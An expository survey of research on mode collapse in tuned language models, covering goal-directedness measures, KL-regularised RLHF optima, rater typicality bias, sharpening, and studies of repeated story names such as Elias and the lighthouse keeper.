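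The same method can distinguish a goal from a means to it. Kenton and colleagues note that the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice once its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. OpenAI could have repeated the sentiment model's training with a scorer that ignored weddings. If the stories had then ended in birthday parties, weddings would have been only a means to a high score.

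MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score instead of a yes or no. They ask how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a given goal predicts what it does, compared with guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random way of acting that achieves it. They then take whichever of these best predicts the observed behaviour. For a single choice among *n* actions, with *q* for the probabilities that such a policy gives,

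$$\text{score} = \max_q \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(\text{action}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

In the simplest case, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always turns left scores zero, because it finds the cheese no more often than a random mouse.

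The mouse that always turns left is a useful comparison for mode collapse. Its behaviour never varies, yet the score gives no reason to think it wants cheese. A high score requires different actions in different situations that lead to the same result. To score highly on story endings, a model would have to reach the wedding through different events in different stories, rather than add a stock paragraph to each one.

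The score depends heavily on the choice of goal. If the goal can be any property of the model's own text, a model that always writes the same sentence gets the maximum score for the goal of writing that sentence. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A better target would be something partly outside the model's control, such as the ending of a story it writes in turns with someone else.

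One of their experiments also helps to rank the 2022 cases. In a small grid world, they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the score for reaching it fell. When many ways of acting lead to a goal, reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Many continuations would lead to the attorney's exit, so it is weak evidence. Far fewer would bring every story to a wedding party, so that ending would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had recorded it properly.

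Some philosophers doubt that such scores measure anything objective. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the scores only show how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Random movement then looks the same as a determined search for the black hole, so whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller describes the situation. The same problem arises with a story prompt that nearly always leads to one ending.

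Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely to specify a goal, since a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. The wedding model might similarly have aimed at weddings, parties, cheerful text or a high score. All four could fit the same set of stories, which is a good reason not to expect one correct description of a model's goal. This is less of a problem for the dispute over mode collapse, which only requires comparing a goal description with a description of token probabilities. If a model finds new routes to its usual ending after someone blocks the old route, a description that mentions the ending predicts more than a list of likely tokens, even if the exact goal stays unclear.

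### Predictable text as a way of planning

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) give the most developed version of this account in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They argue that a model must predict roughly what it will write later to produce a long, coherent answer. RLHF would then favour models that keep returning to text they can rely on, and this planning would make their output less varied.

Li and colleagues first compared RLHF-tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token. The tuned models did worse on every collection, even on chat and instruction data like the text used to tune them. Further training on each collection did not remove the gap. They also gave the Llama 2 models stories with the last word missing and counted the wrong tokens that each model ranked above the right one.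 The average rose from 7.6 in the base model to 10.0 in the tuned model at 7 billion parameters, and from 6.2 to 8.6 at 70 billion. This count depends only on the order of the tokens, so greater confidence alone can't explain the increase.

When the tuned models continued text they had generated themselves, their top token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the base models. On text written by people, the tuned models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did. So the tuned models seem to be highly confident mainly when they continue their own text.

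Li and colleagues looked for repeated sequences of text by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a total probability *p*. With *p* at 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones, both used a roughly similar variety of short phrases. In the 70-billion-parameter models, about 49% of four-token sequences were unique in the base model's answers and 44% in the tuned model's. But the tuned models reused long phrases much more. The most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of their answers on average, almost twice the share for the base models, and about a quarter of the tuned models' answers shared a 25-token sequence.

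Li and colleagues then lined up the answers to each prompt with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The tuned models' answers overlapped most near the beginning and the end. They also looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. In their examples, the tuned models' answers contained several of these spans in the same order, with different wording in between, while the base models' answers had no such structure. This is close to gwern's picture of varied wording with a fixed ending.

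Li and colleagues draw their explanation from reinforcement learning. Planning is pointless in a world where every action leads to a random result. A base model's output is a bit like that, because one unlucky token can send the rest of the text in a new direction, and a long answer has hundreds of chances for this to happen. A model in training can avoid the problem by staying close to passages that have earned high rewards and that it can reliably continue. They suggest that any method of turning a text predictor into something that acts would cause a similar loss of variety, but this argument is theoretical, and their experiments cover only RLHF.

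The anchor spans are good evidence that whole answers follow a repeated outline, but a model could learn such an outline without planning. The prompts included questions about the differences between Python and JavaScript and the uses of gene editing, where any competent answer covers much the same points. Tuning data full of answers with similar openings and conclusions would add to the overlap. Base models that don't treat a prompt as a question would widen the gap between tuned and base models. Li and colleagues mention concurrent work by Lake, Choi and Durrett, who partly reproduced the effect of tuning on diversity by prompting a base model.

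Li and colleagues looked for signs of foresight inside the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The classifier did better on the tuned model's own text than on the base model's. But three tokens is too short a range to show that the model is planning an ending, and more predictable text is easier to predict ahead whether or not the model is planning. The base model's internal state also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's internal state predicted the base model's text, which suggests that tuning had mostly narrowed what the base model could already write. To show steering, an experimenter would have to remove or block an anchor span and see whether the model changed the text before the next anchor span to reach it.

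## The case for amplified likely tokens

Paul Christiano, janus's source for the wedding parties, replied under janus's post that he thought the collapse in text-davinci-002 had a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI wanted the model to do what the user asked as well as it could, rather than sample what people might write. If a user asks whether something is true and the model puts the chance at 80%, the best answer is "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the rest. A model not quite good enough to say "Probably" may say "Yes" every time.

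Christiano suspected that much of what tuning teaches is to stick with the temperature-0 answer wherever possible, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. On this amplification account, tuning mainly moves probability onto tokens that were already the most likely under the base model. This could also explain why collapse carried over to unfamiliar prompts such as greentexts, which surprised janus. If tuning mainly scaled up all the logits, it would concentrate probability on the most likely tokens for every prompt, including kinds of text that no rater ever saw.

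### Scaling up every logit

Multiplying every logit by 5 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. Both raise each probability to the fifth power and then rescale the results to add up to one, which is called sharpening. If a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sharpening changes them to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

| Token | Base model | Power 2 | Power 5 |
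|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 65.8% | 91.9% |
| Second | 30% | 23.7% | 7.1% |
| Third | 20% | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 1.23 bits | 0.45 bits |

The tokens stay in the same order, but the ratios between their probabilities grow. The first token starts out 2.5 times as likely as the third and ends up about 98 times as likely. Raising the original probabilities to a power of about nine would bring the first token's probability to 99%, a level of confidence janus often saw in text-davinci-002.

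In the greentext check of March 2023, davinci often produced the usual exit without any tuning when sampled at a temperature of 0.3. That temperature sharpens the distribution by raising token probabilities to the power of about 3.3.

Tuning must do more than amplify likely tokens, as Christiano said. Base models show certain faults at temperature 0. Three of the ten greentexts from davinci, a base model, got stuck repeating themselves. text-davinci-002 avoided some of these faults, but not all of them.

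Janus's temperature experiments also count against pure scaling. If tuning had multiplied every logit by nine, sampling at a temperature of 9 would exactly restore the base model, and text sampled at 1.9 would still be much more cautious than ordinary base-model text. But text-davinci-002 soon produced nonsense at 1.9. Tuning therefore seems to have widened the gap between the top token and its sensible rivals without proportionally widening the gap between the top token and nonsense. This evidence comes from a single prompt, a question about bugs, but it is enough to rule out pure scaling on that prompt.

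### The optimum under a KL penalty

Christiano's reply gives an intuition about what tuning teaches. For RLHF, there is also a mathematical result about where training should end up. Let *y* stand for a whole response, *R*(*y*) for its reward, π₀ for the model before RLHF and π for the model after it. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

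Now define a new distribution π\*, in which *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So the best possible tuned model gives each response its old probability times the exponential of reward divided by β. In practice, π₀ has usually already had supervised tuning, so it may be less varied than a true base model.

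GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how varied that optimum is. For two responses, *Z* cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)} \times e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

Take two responses that were equally likely before training, one of which scores 0.1 higher than the other.

| β | Odds in favour of the better response |
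|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the penalty. With a penalty that weak, a model that learns perfectly will nearly always give the top-scoring response, even if its lead is slight. They conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, not a failure of training.

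*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty guarantees against collapse because any response with a nonzero probability before training keeps a nonzero probability afterwards. The premise is true, but the guarantee has no practical value, because a probability such as 10⁻⁴³ is nonzero and still too small for any user to ever see the response.

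Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. The KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. One direction mainly penalizes writing texts that the target makes unlikely, and the other mainly penalizes missing texts that the target makes likely. Reinforcement learning uses the first direction, which has a reputation for settling on a single peak, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of variety to it. GX-Chen and colleagues think the reputation comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match many peaks in either direction. The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* partly supports them, because it sets the weight on entropy to zero, which puts all of the target's probability on the top-scoring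 response regardless of the direction used.

GX-Chen and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a remedy. They raised the rewards of good but unlikely responses by just enough to cancel the old model's preference for likely ones. Quality and variety both improved in language models and in models that design molecules. This improvement from changing the rewards alone is good evidence that the target was at least part of the problem.

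The formula does not always amplify what was already likely. In one of their examples, a response with a probability of about 1.7% has a reward of 0.75, and a response with a probability of 0.26% has a reward of 1. Once β falls below roughly 0.13, the second response becomes more likely than the first. A large enough reward can make almost any response likely. If a story had one chance in a million of ending in a wedding party, and that ending scored one point more than any other, a β of 0.05 would make the odds nearly 500 to 1 in favour of the wedding. The formula can therefore account for the wedding parties as the effect of a strong reward on an unlikely ending, rather than as the amplification of a likely one.

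### Raters who like familiar text

For RLHF to amplify likely text, rewards have to favour it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the people who rate responses supply this preference. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to think text more truthful when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the reward into true quality and a bonus for typical text, using the base model's own probability to measure how typical a response is:

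$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

They call a positive α typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent, 1 + α/β, is above one whenever α is positive. Among responses of equal quality, the last factor cancels, leaving only the sharpening from this exponent. Typicality should therefore have the most influence on prompts for jokes or stories, which have many acceptable answers. The last factor also helps with Christiano's reservation about temperature-0 faults, because a story that repeats itself endlessly may be very probable under the base model and still get a very low score.

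To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more probable under a base model got the higher helpfulness rating more often than expected by chance. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5 Base. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's typicality multiplied its odds of being rated more helpful by about 1.4 to 1.5.

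They found the same tendency in four other preference datasets. Under five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of the four datasets, so that dataset is not evidence about human taste.

The bias looks real, but its cause is less clear. Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs only on correctness, so the more typical responses may also have been clearer or better organised. If so, some of the apparent preference for familiar text would be a preference for good writing.

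Converting α into an amount of sharpening is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the exponent applies to the probability of a whole response. If every response has *n* tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(*n*β). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token response, which is severe sharpening, but only 1.06 for a hundred-token response, which is hardly any. At the β of 0.001 that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the exponent for a hundred-token response is also 6.7, though a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards. Typicality bias could therefore explain a strong collapse in stories or almost none, depending on numbers that nobody outside OpenAI has for the 2022 models.

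It also isn't obvious that any of this applies to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME. But FeedME's selection by raters has a similar effect. If familiar texts earn the top mark more often, the model will produce more of them. GX-Chen and colleagues note that methods which filter for high-scoring samples and then imitate them approximate a target concentrated on high rewards.

Imitation doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse. Some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and tuning could bring variety closer to that of the data whether it started too high or too low. So the account needs an assumption about which samples OpenAI kept for FeedME, and OpenAI has not made that selection public.

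### How one of several good answers wins

Without typicality bias, the optimum preserves the odds between equally good answers. If a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 9% and 1%, and both earn the same reward, the odds between them should still be 9 to 1 after training, whatever the value of β. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, though, and the odds can become more uneven along the way.

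*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) describes a simple case with unequal rewards. A model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", worth 1 point, or "party", worth 0.5. Each update depends on the reward minus a running estimate of the model's usual reward. The estimate starts at zero and is set to the latest reward after each try.

1. The model writes "wedding" and beats the estimate by 1, so the logit for "wedding" goes up by 1. Its probability rises from 50% to 73%, and the estimate becomes 1.
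2. The model writes "party" and falls short by 0.5, so the logit for "party" goes down. The probability of "wedding" rises to 82%, and the estimate drops to 0.5.
3. Another "party" exactly meets the estimate and changes nothing.
4. The next "wedding" beats the lowered estimate by 0.5, and its probability rises to 88%.

The same half-point advantage can keep reinforcing "wedding" indefinitely. Turner proposed comparing each reward with an estimate for that word. In this example, the updates then stop, and the probability of "wedding" settles at a little over 60%.

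Commenters disagreed with the diagnosis. One blamed the jumpy running estimate, which a smaller or shrinking learning rate would steady, and thought the estimate was unrelated to mode collapse. It is also unsurprising that training that only maximises reward ends up always choosing the word with the higher reward. Einhorn's experiment is weak evidence because it used a tiny network playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the modified method gave inconsistent results from run to run. Turner later said he now considered RLHF less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had when he wrote the analysis, though he stood by the theory under its assumptions.

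Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the harder case of equal rewards. They assume a model with a separate logit for each possible answer and many tiny updates that increase the average reward. Let *p* be the probability of an answer and *a* its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Then for answers *i* and *j*,

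$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

A model gets more feedback on answers it gives more often, so each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability. If two answers are equally good and better than average, training reinforces the more common one more strongly, making it even more common.

The effect can be large. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 6% and 4%, and a single wrong answer has the other 90%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Solving the equation until the wrong answer falls to 1% gives odds of about 12 to 1 between the two correct answers, up from 1.5 to 1, even though both earn the same reward.

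Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable whatever the regularisation, because their equation covers only training for average reward alone. A KL penalty changes the objective, and once training has converged, equally good answers return to their original odds relative to one another. Likely answers are also amplified only when some other answers are worse. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The effect could therefore be weak for a one-word request such as "Name a tree", where nearly every reply is fine, unless the reward model scores some trees higher than others.

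The proposed remedy divides each reward by how often the answer comes up. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected method covered all four. The distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

### Scores for single answers and random numbers

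Christiano also pointed out that a reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't reward variety, even when a user asks for a random number and wants the answers to vary between requests.

Only the KL penalty then keeps the numbers spread out, and it also has to counteract any slightly higher score that 97 gets by accident. Suppose the starting model gives every number the same probability, just under 1%, and the reward model scores 97 higher than the rest by 0.1. At the optimum, the probability of 97 is about 7% with β at 0.05, about 60% at 0.02 and 99.5% at 0.01. The top numbers that janus saw had probabilities of roughly 10% to 70%.

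The calculation applies only to RLHF, but the individual scores that raters gave for FeedME also don't account for repeated answers. A rater who gives "97" a seven out of seven doesn't know how many other samples were also 97, and OpenAI could have put all of them into the tuning data.

Christiano expected RLHF to reach a reasonable random strategy eventually, but thought it might take orders of magnitude more ratings. A likely reason is that accidental differences between numbers would have to shrink well below β. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of ratings, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many ratings. One reader of the same thread proposed showing raters three outputs from each model at a time, which could let them mark down a model for repeating itself.

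The problem persists in later models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models to choose evenly among options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the top option's logit was more than 14 above its rival's, giving odds of over a million to one. To produce those odds from a base preference of 2 to 1, sharpening would have to raise the probabilities to a power of about 20. A power that high is possible, but it makes amplification a less natural explanation here than for a favourite tree. Sharpening also has to start from the base model's favourite, and on janus's prompt davinci slightly favoured 42, not 97.

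### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Scaling up logits and applying the exponent in the formula for typicality bias can favour different openings, because scaling sharpens one token at a time while the exponent applies to whole responses.

Suppose a text can begin with opening A or opening B. A has only one continuation, and that complete text has a probability of 0.4. B has six continuations, and each complete text has a probability of 0.1. The base model therefore starts with A 40% of the time and B 60%.

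| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Square each token's probability | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Square each whole text's probability | 0.4² = 0.16 | 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 | 73% |

Token-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of B's continuations before squaring the total, so B gains, whereas sequence-level sharpening squares each text's probability first, which makes B's six modest continuations very small. At temperature 0, a token-level sampler would always choose B and produce a text with probability 0.1, even though a text with probability 0.4 was available.

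Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening the distribution over whole sequences is not, in general, the same as sharpening the distribution over each next token. They describe sequence sharpening as having "an implicit bias towards planning". Sequence sharpening favours openings that lead to a few very likely texts over openings that lead to many unlikely ones, and which kind an opening is depends entirely on what comes later.

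One program does this with an untuned model. It drafts some text, picks a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each version. After many rounds, the drafts approximate a sample from the sharpened distribution. The method needs no reward or further training, yet it nearly matched a model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and outperformed it on a set of programming problems. So the base model's probabilities and an exponent can be enough to produce word choices that serve later text.

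Karan and Du also report that their method kept more variety across repeated attempts than reinforcement learning did. This would count against the amplification account, since it suggests that reinforcement learning removes more variety than sharpening requires. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) tested a method meant to approximate the sharpened distribution more closely. The chance that at least one of several attempts was right improved at a power of 1.5 but fell as the power rose further. Some of the variety in Karan and Du's results may therefore depend on how closely their program approximated the sharpened distribution. The 2026 paper also reports that accurate sharpening helps only when the base model is already fairly good at the task.

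Karan and Du's program can try out whole continuations and discard them, but a tuned model has to choose its next token without doing so. To behave like the sharpened distribution, its computation for that token must include some information about where each opening leads. The same is true for matching the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies the old probability of each token by the average of *e*^(*R*/β) over the ways the old model might continue from there. A model could get this information by working out later text in advance, or it could have learned by repetition that some openings do well.

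This makes the two accounts more similar than they seemed in 2022. In a model that sharpens the distribution over whole texts, an opening becomes more likely because of the text it leads to, which is close to the goal-pursuit account. The difference is that the model favors whatever continuation is most likely under the base model from the current point, rather than a particular ending.

Even a return to the usual ending after an edit may not distinguish goal pursuit from sharpened token probabilities. Suppose that after the edit the base model gives its usual closing sentence, always in the same words, a probability of 30%, and gives each of 70 new endings a probability of 1%. If sharpening squares these probabilities, the usual ending has a weight of 0.09 and the new endings have a combined weight of 0.007, so the usual ending comes back 93% of the time. The closing line about leaving it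 "up to the individual" is the kind of set phrase that sharpening would make more common in this way. A better test would use an edit after which the base model strongly favours one different ending. Sharpening should then produce that ending, while a model aiming at its usual ending should still try to return to it.

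## The case for changed expectations and tuning data

Amplification does not easily explain outputs that were unlikely under the base model, such as 97 on janus's number prompt. Two other accounts can explain them without supposing that the model has a goal. On the changed-prior account, tuning changes the model's predictions about what kind of world its text comes from. On the tuning-data account, the model copies patterns that appear too often in its demonstrations or preference data.

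### A predictor of a politer world

Jozdien (2022) developed the changed-prior account in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, building on a long comment under janus's post. A base model's prior is its expectations, learned from the web, about which texts are common. Tuning then adds unusually polite and neutral text. In Jozdien's view, this shifts the model's expectations towards a world where people write like that much more often, and the model goes on predicting text as before. In such a world, people usually evade questions that look controversial, even one about bugs.

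Jozdien explains the attorney greentext by saying that hostile scenes are rare in this world, and that a narrator walking out of a tense conversation is more likely than the conversation suddenly turning friendly. Suppose, for illustration, that tuning makes worsening arguments 20 times less likely and changes nothing else.

| What happens next | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The argument gets worse | 60% | 7% |
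| The narrator leaves | 30% | 70% |
| Everyone becomes friendly | 10% | 23% |

The narrator now leaves more than twice as often, although no rater rewarded leaving. The odds of leaving versus friendliness are still 3 to 1.

Jozdien explains the edited replies in the same way. If someone inserts an unlikely sentence, a good predictor should drift back to what is normal in its world. Jozdien tried this with a wedding toast interrupted by "you are a murderer", and the toast became wholesome again. The section break before one of the wedding parties would then be another way for the text to return to a likely story. Jozdien also thought the heavy weight of the new text narrows the model's range of possible worlds, which would explain why text-davinci-002 gave some tokens such high probability.

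The structure is the same as in xuan's mixture of goals, with worlds in place of writers. But the changed-prior account fits better with the news that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME. FeedME tunes a model by imitation, which would be expected to change the kind of text the model predicts.

### Tuning as a Bayesian update

The idea already had a mathematical version for RLHF. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The best possible model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or share it among any texts tied for first place. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text.

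With the penalty, the optimum is the old probability times the exponential of reward divided by β. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, where the model before RLHF is the prior and the exponential is the evidence. In the simplest case, a ban on swearing, every text with a swear word gets zero probability and the others keep their relative odds. The result is still in use, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper about AI agents, proves it again.

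Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the model's output fluent and varied, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the same objective is designed to collapse. Both conclusions follow from one formula, and which one applies depends on β, the strength of the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one gives an update close to what would follow if the evidence were absolutely true. It adds that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping the training early, at a set distance from the original model.

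Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading leaves some regularities unexplained. For example, in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, which the Bayesian reading does not predict.

### Whether the account explains too much

Jozdien worried that the changed-prior account might explain too much. The worry is justified if the claim is only that tuning amounts to a Bayesian update. For any tuned model, we can divide its probability for each text by the base model's probability and use the ratios as the evidence. Bayes' rule then turns the base model into the tuned one exactly, as long as the base model gave every text some probability. This would work even for a model that planned every sentence with a wedding in mind, so the claim doesn't rule out goal pursuit unless someone limits what the evidence can be.

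For RLHF, the natural restriction is that the evidence depends only on the reward, so two outputs with the same reward must keep the odds relative to each other that they had before training. If the reward model scored all numbers equally, 97 could not become more likely than 42, davinci's slight favourite. Jozdien called the random numbers the hardest part to explain, and suggested that narrowing the range of worlds had disturbed whatever the model uses to produce randomness in some contexts and not in others. That explanation is too vague to help, since it would fit any favourite number. The die result is a bigger problem for the account, because a world full of highly rated text would still have ordinary dice, yet text-davinci-002 strongly favoured the highest number.

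As with xuan's mixture of writers, enough contrary text should also change what a predictor writes, but it need not divert a model that is steering towards an ending. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a story comes from the gentle world, and each hostile line in the prompt is twice as likely in an ordinary world. Ten such lines bring the odds to about even, and twenty make the ordinary world about 1,000 times more likely. An experimenter could estimate the starting odds from some stories and then predict the point at which others should switch to the ordinary world.

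Some evidence goes against the simplest version of the account. If a tuned model predicts text from the world of its tuning data, it should predict such text well. But Li and colleagues found that RLHF-tuned models predicted chat and instruction data worse than their base models did. A defender can reply that the model's world contains only the highest-scoring responses, which would make it narrower than any collection people have written. The account then becomes hard to test, because the model's own output is the only sample of that world.

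The greentext is weaker evidence for the account than it first seemed. Davinci also made characters leave at low temperature, so the exit was already likely without changed expectations. Jozdien also did not rule out goals altogether, tentatively suggesting that reinforcement learning changes little "for a long time" but that strong enough training might turn a predictor into something that optimises for outcomes.

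### Tracing the lighthouse keeper

Under the changed-prior account, tuning can affect texts that look nothing like the tuning data. The tuning-data account makes a narrower claim, which researchers can check by searching the data. Janus first offered this kind of explanation for the bugs question, guessing that the model had over-learned a diplomatic reply. Gwern later explained ChatGPT's habit of rhyming in a similar way. Raters find rhyme easy to judge and tend to prefer it, so rhymed quatrains would have won most comparisons. The model then wrote them even for people who asked for something else.

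OpenAI never published the data that would settle these cases. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data for its OLMo 3 models, and Hamilton and Mimno used it in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* to look for the source of a current example. They gave five plain requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, repeating each request a thousand times per model. They then used another model to extract the names, places and professions from the 20,000 stories, and a statistical test to narrow these to the 11 most dominant words.

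At least one of the 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character named Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno compared the frequency of these words with their frequency in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, in fiction from OLMo's pretraining data, and in the stories in its post-training data (everything used for tuning). The figures are occurrences per million words.

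| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, which suggests that they come from tuning. But the models use them far more often than the post-training stories do. Elias is about 46 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the post-training stories, and lighthouses are about 300 times as frequent. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share is 3.0% in the supervised tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

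Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency alone cannot explain the lighthouses. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction or has adult content, so they speculate that tuning steers models away from both and leaves the harmless lighthouse stories. This can only be part of the answer, because filtering alone would have to remove all but about one in 190 of the other stories to raise the share from 3,053 in 78,958 to 88.3%.

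That calculation may be unfair to the tuning-data account, because a model learns what to write for a given prompt. When someone asks for fan fiction about a video game, the story won't include a lighthouse, and a model learns little from such stories about how to respond to a bare "Write a story". A better comparison would be the share of replies to equally vague requests that include a lighthouse, which could be much higher than 4%.

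DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one, so it does little to change the probability of a name that is equally common in both. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. Their 8.0% shows that the words appeared in those answers, but not that they were more common there than in the rejected ones.

Finding Elara in the tuning data doesn't explain how she got there, either. She almost never appears in novels or web fiction, so earlier language models probably wrote many of her stories. Developers often tune new models on the output of older ones, which would help explain why competing companies' models share the same characters. If earlier models did write the stories, the original collapse happened in one of them, and OLMo's data can't explain why.

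### What happens when someone bans Elara

If models collapsed only because they copied certain names, banning those names should mostly fix the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a study of 20 models and 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given objects or ideas. With no special instructions, a model's most common name accounted for 21% to 23% of its named characters on average, and two characters picked at random from its stories shared a name about 7% of the time.

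Real-world popularity does not fully explain the favourite names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequently generated names was among the five most popular in the civil registry. In French, Leo topped both lists, but the name accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and only 0.7% of births.

The researchers then gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Gemma switched to Hemlock, using it 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say the replacements were just as concentrated as the originals, but in their own figures, the chance that two characters shared a name fell from about 7% to 1.6%. Still, most of the remaining 1.6% came from new favourites, so the ban shifted part of the repetition to other names.

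The strangest result came from Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters. Given a list of forbidden names, it began naming characters and used the name Zorvath 78 times. That name is very unlikely to be common in any tuning set. Tuning data may determine which name comes first, but something else makes the models settle on a replacement so readily. Sharpening would do so, because removing the top tokens and rescaling the rest makes the next name in line the most likely one.

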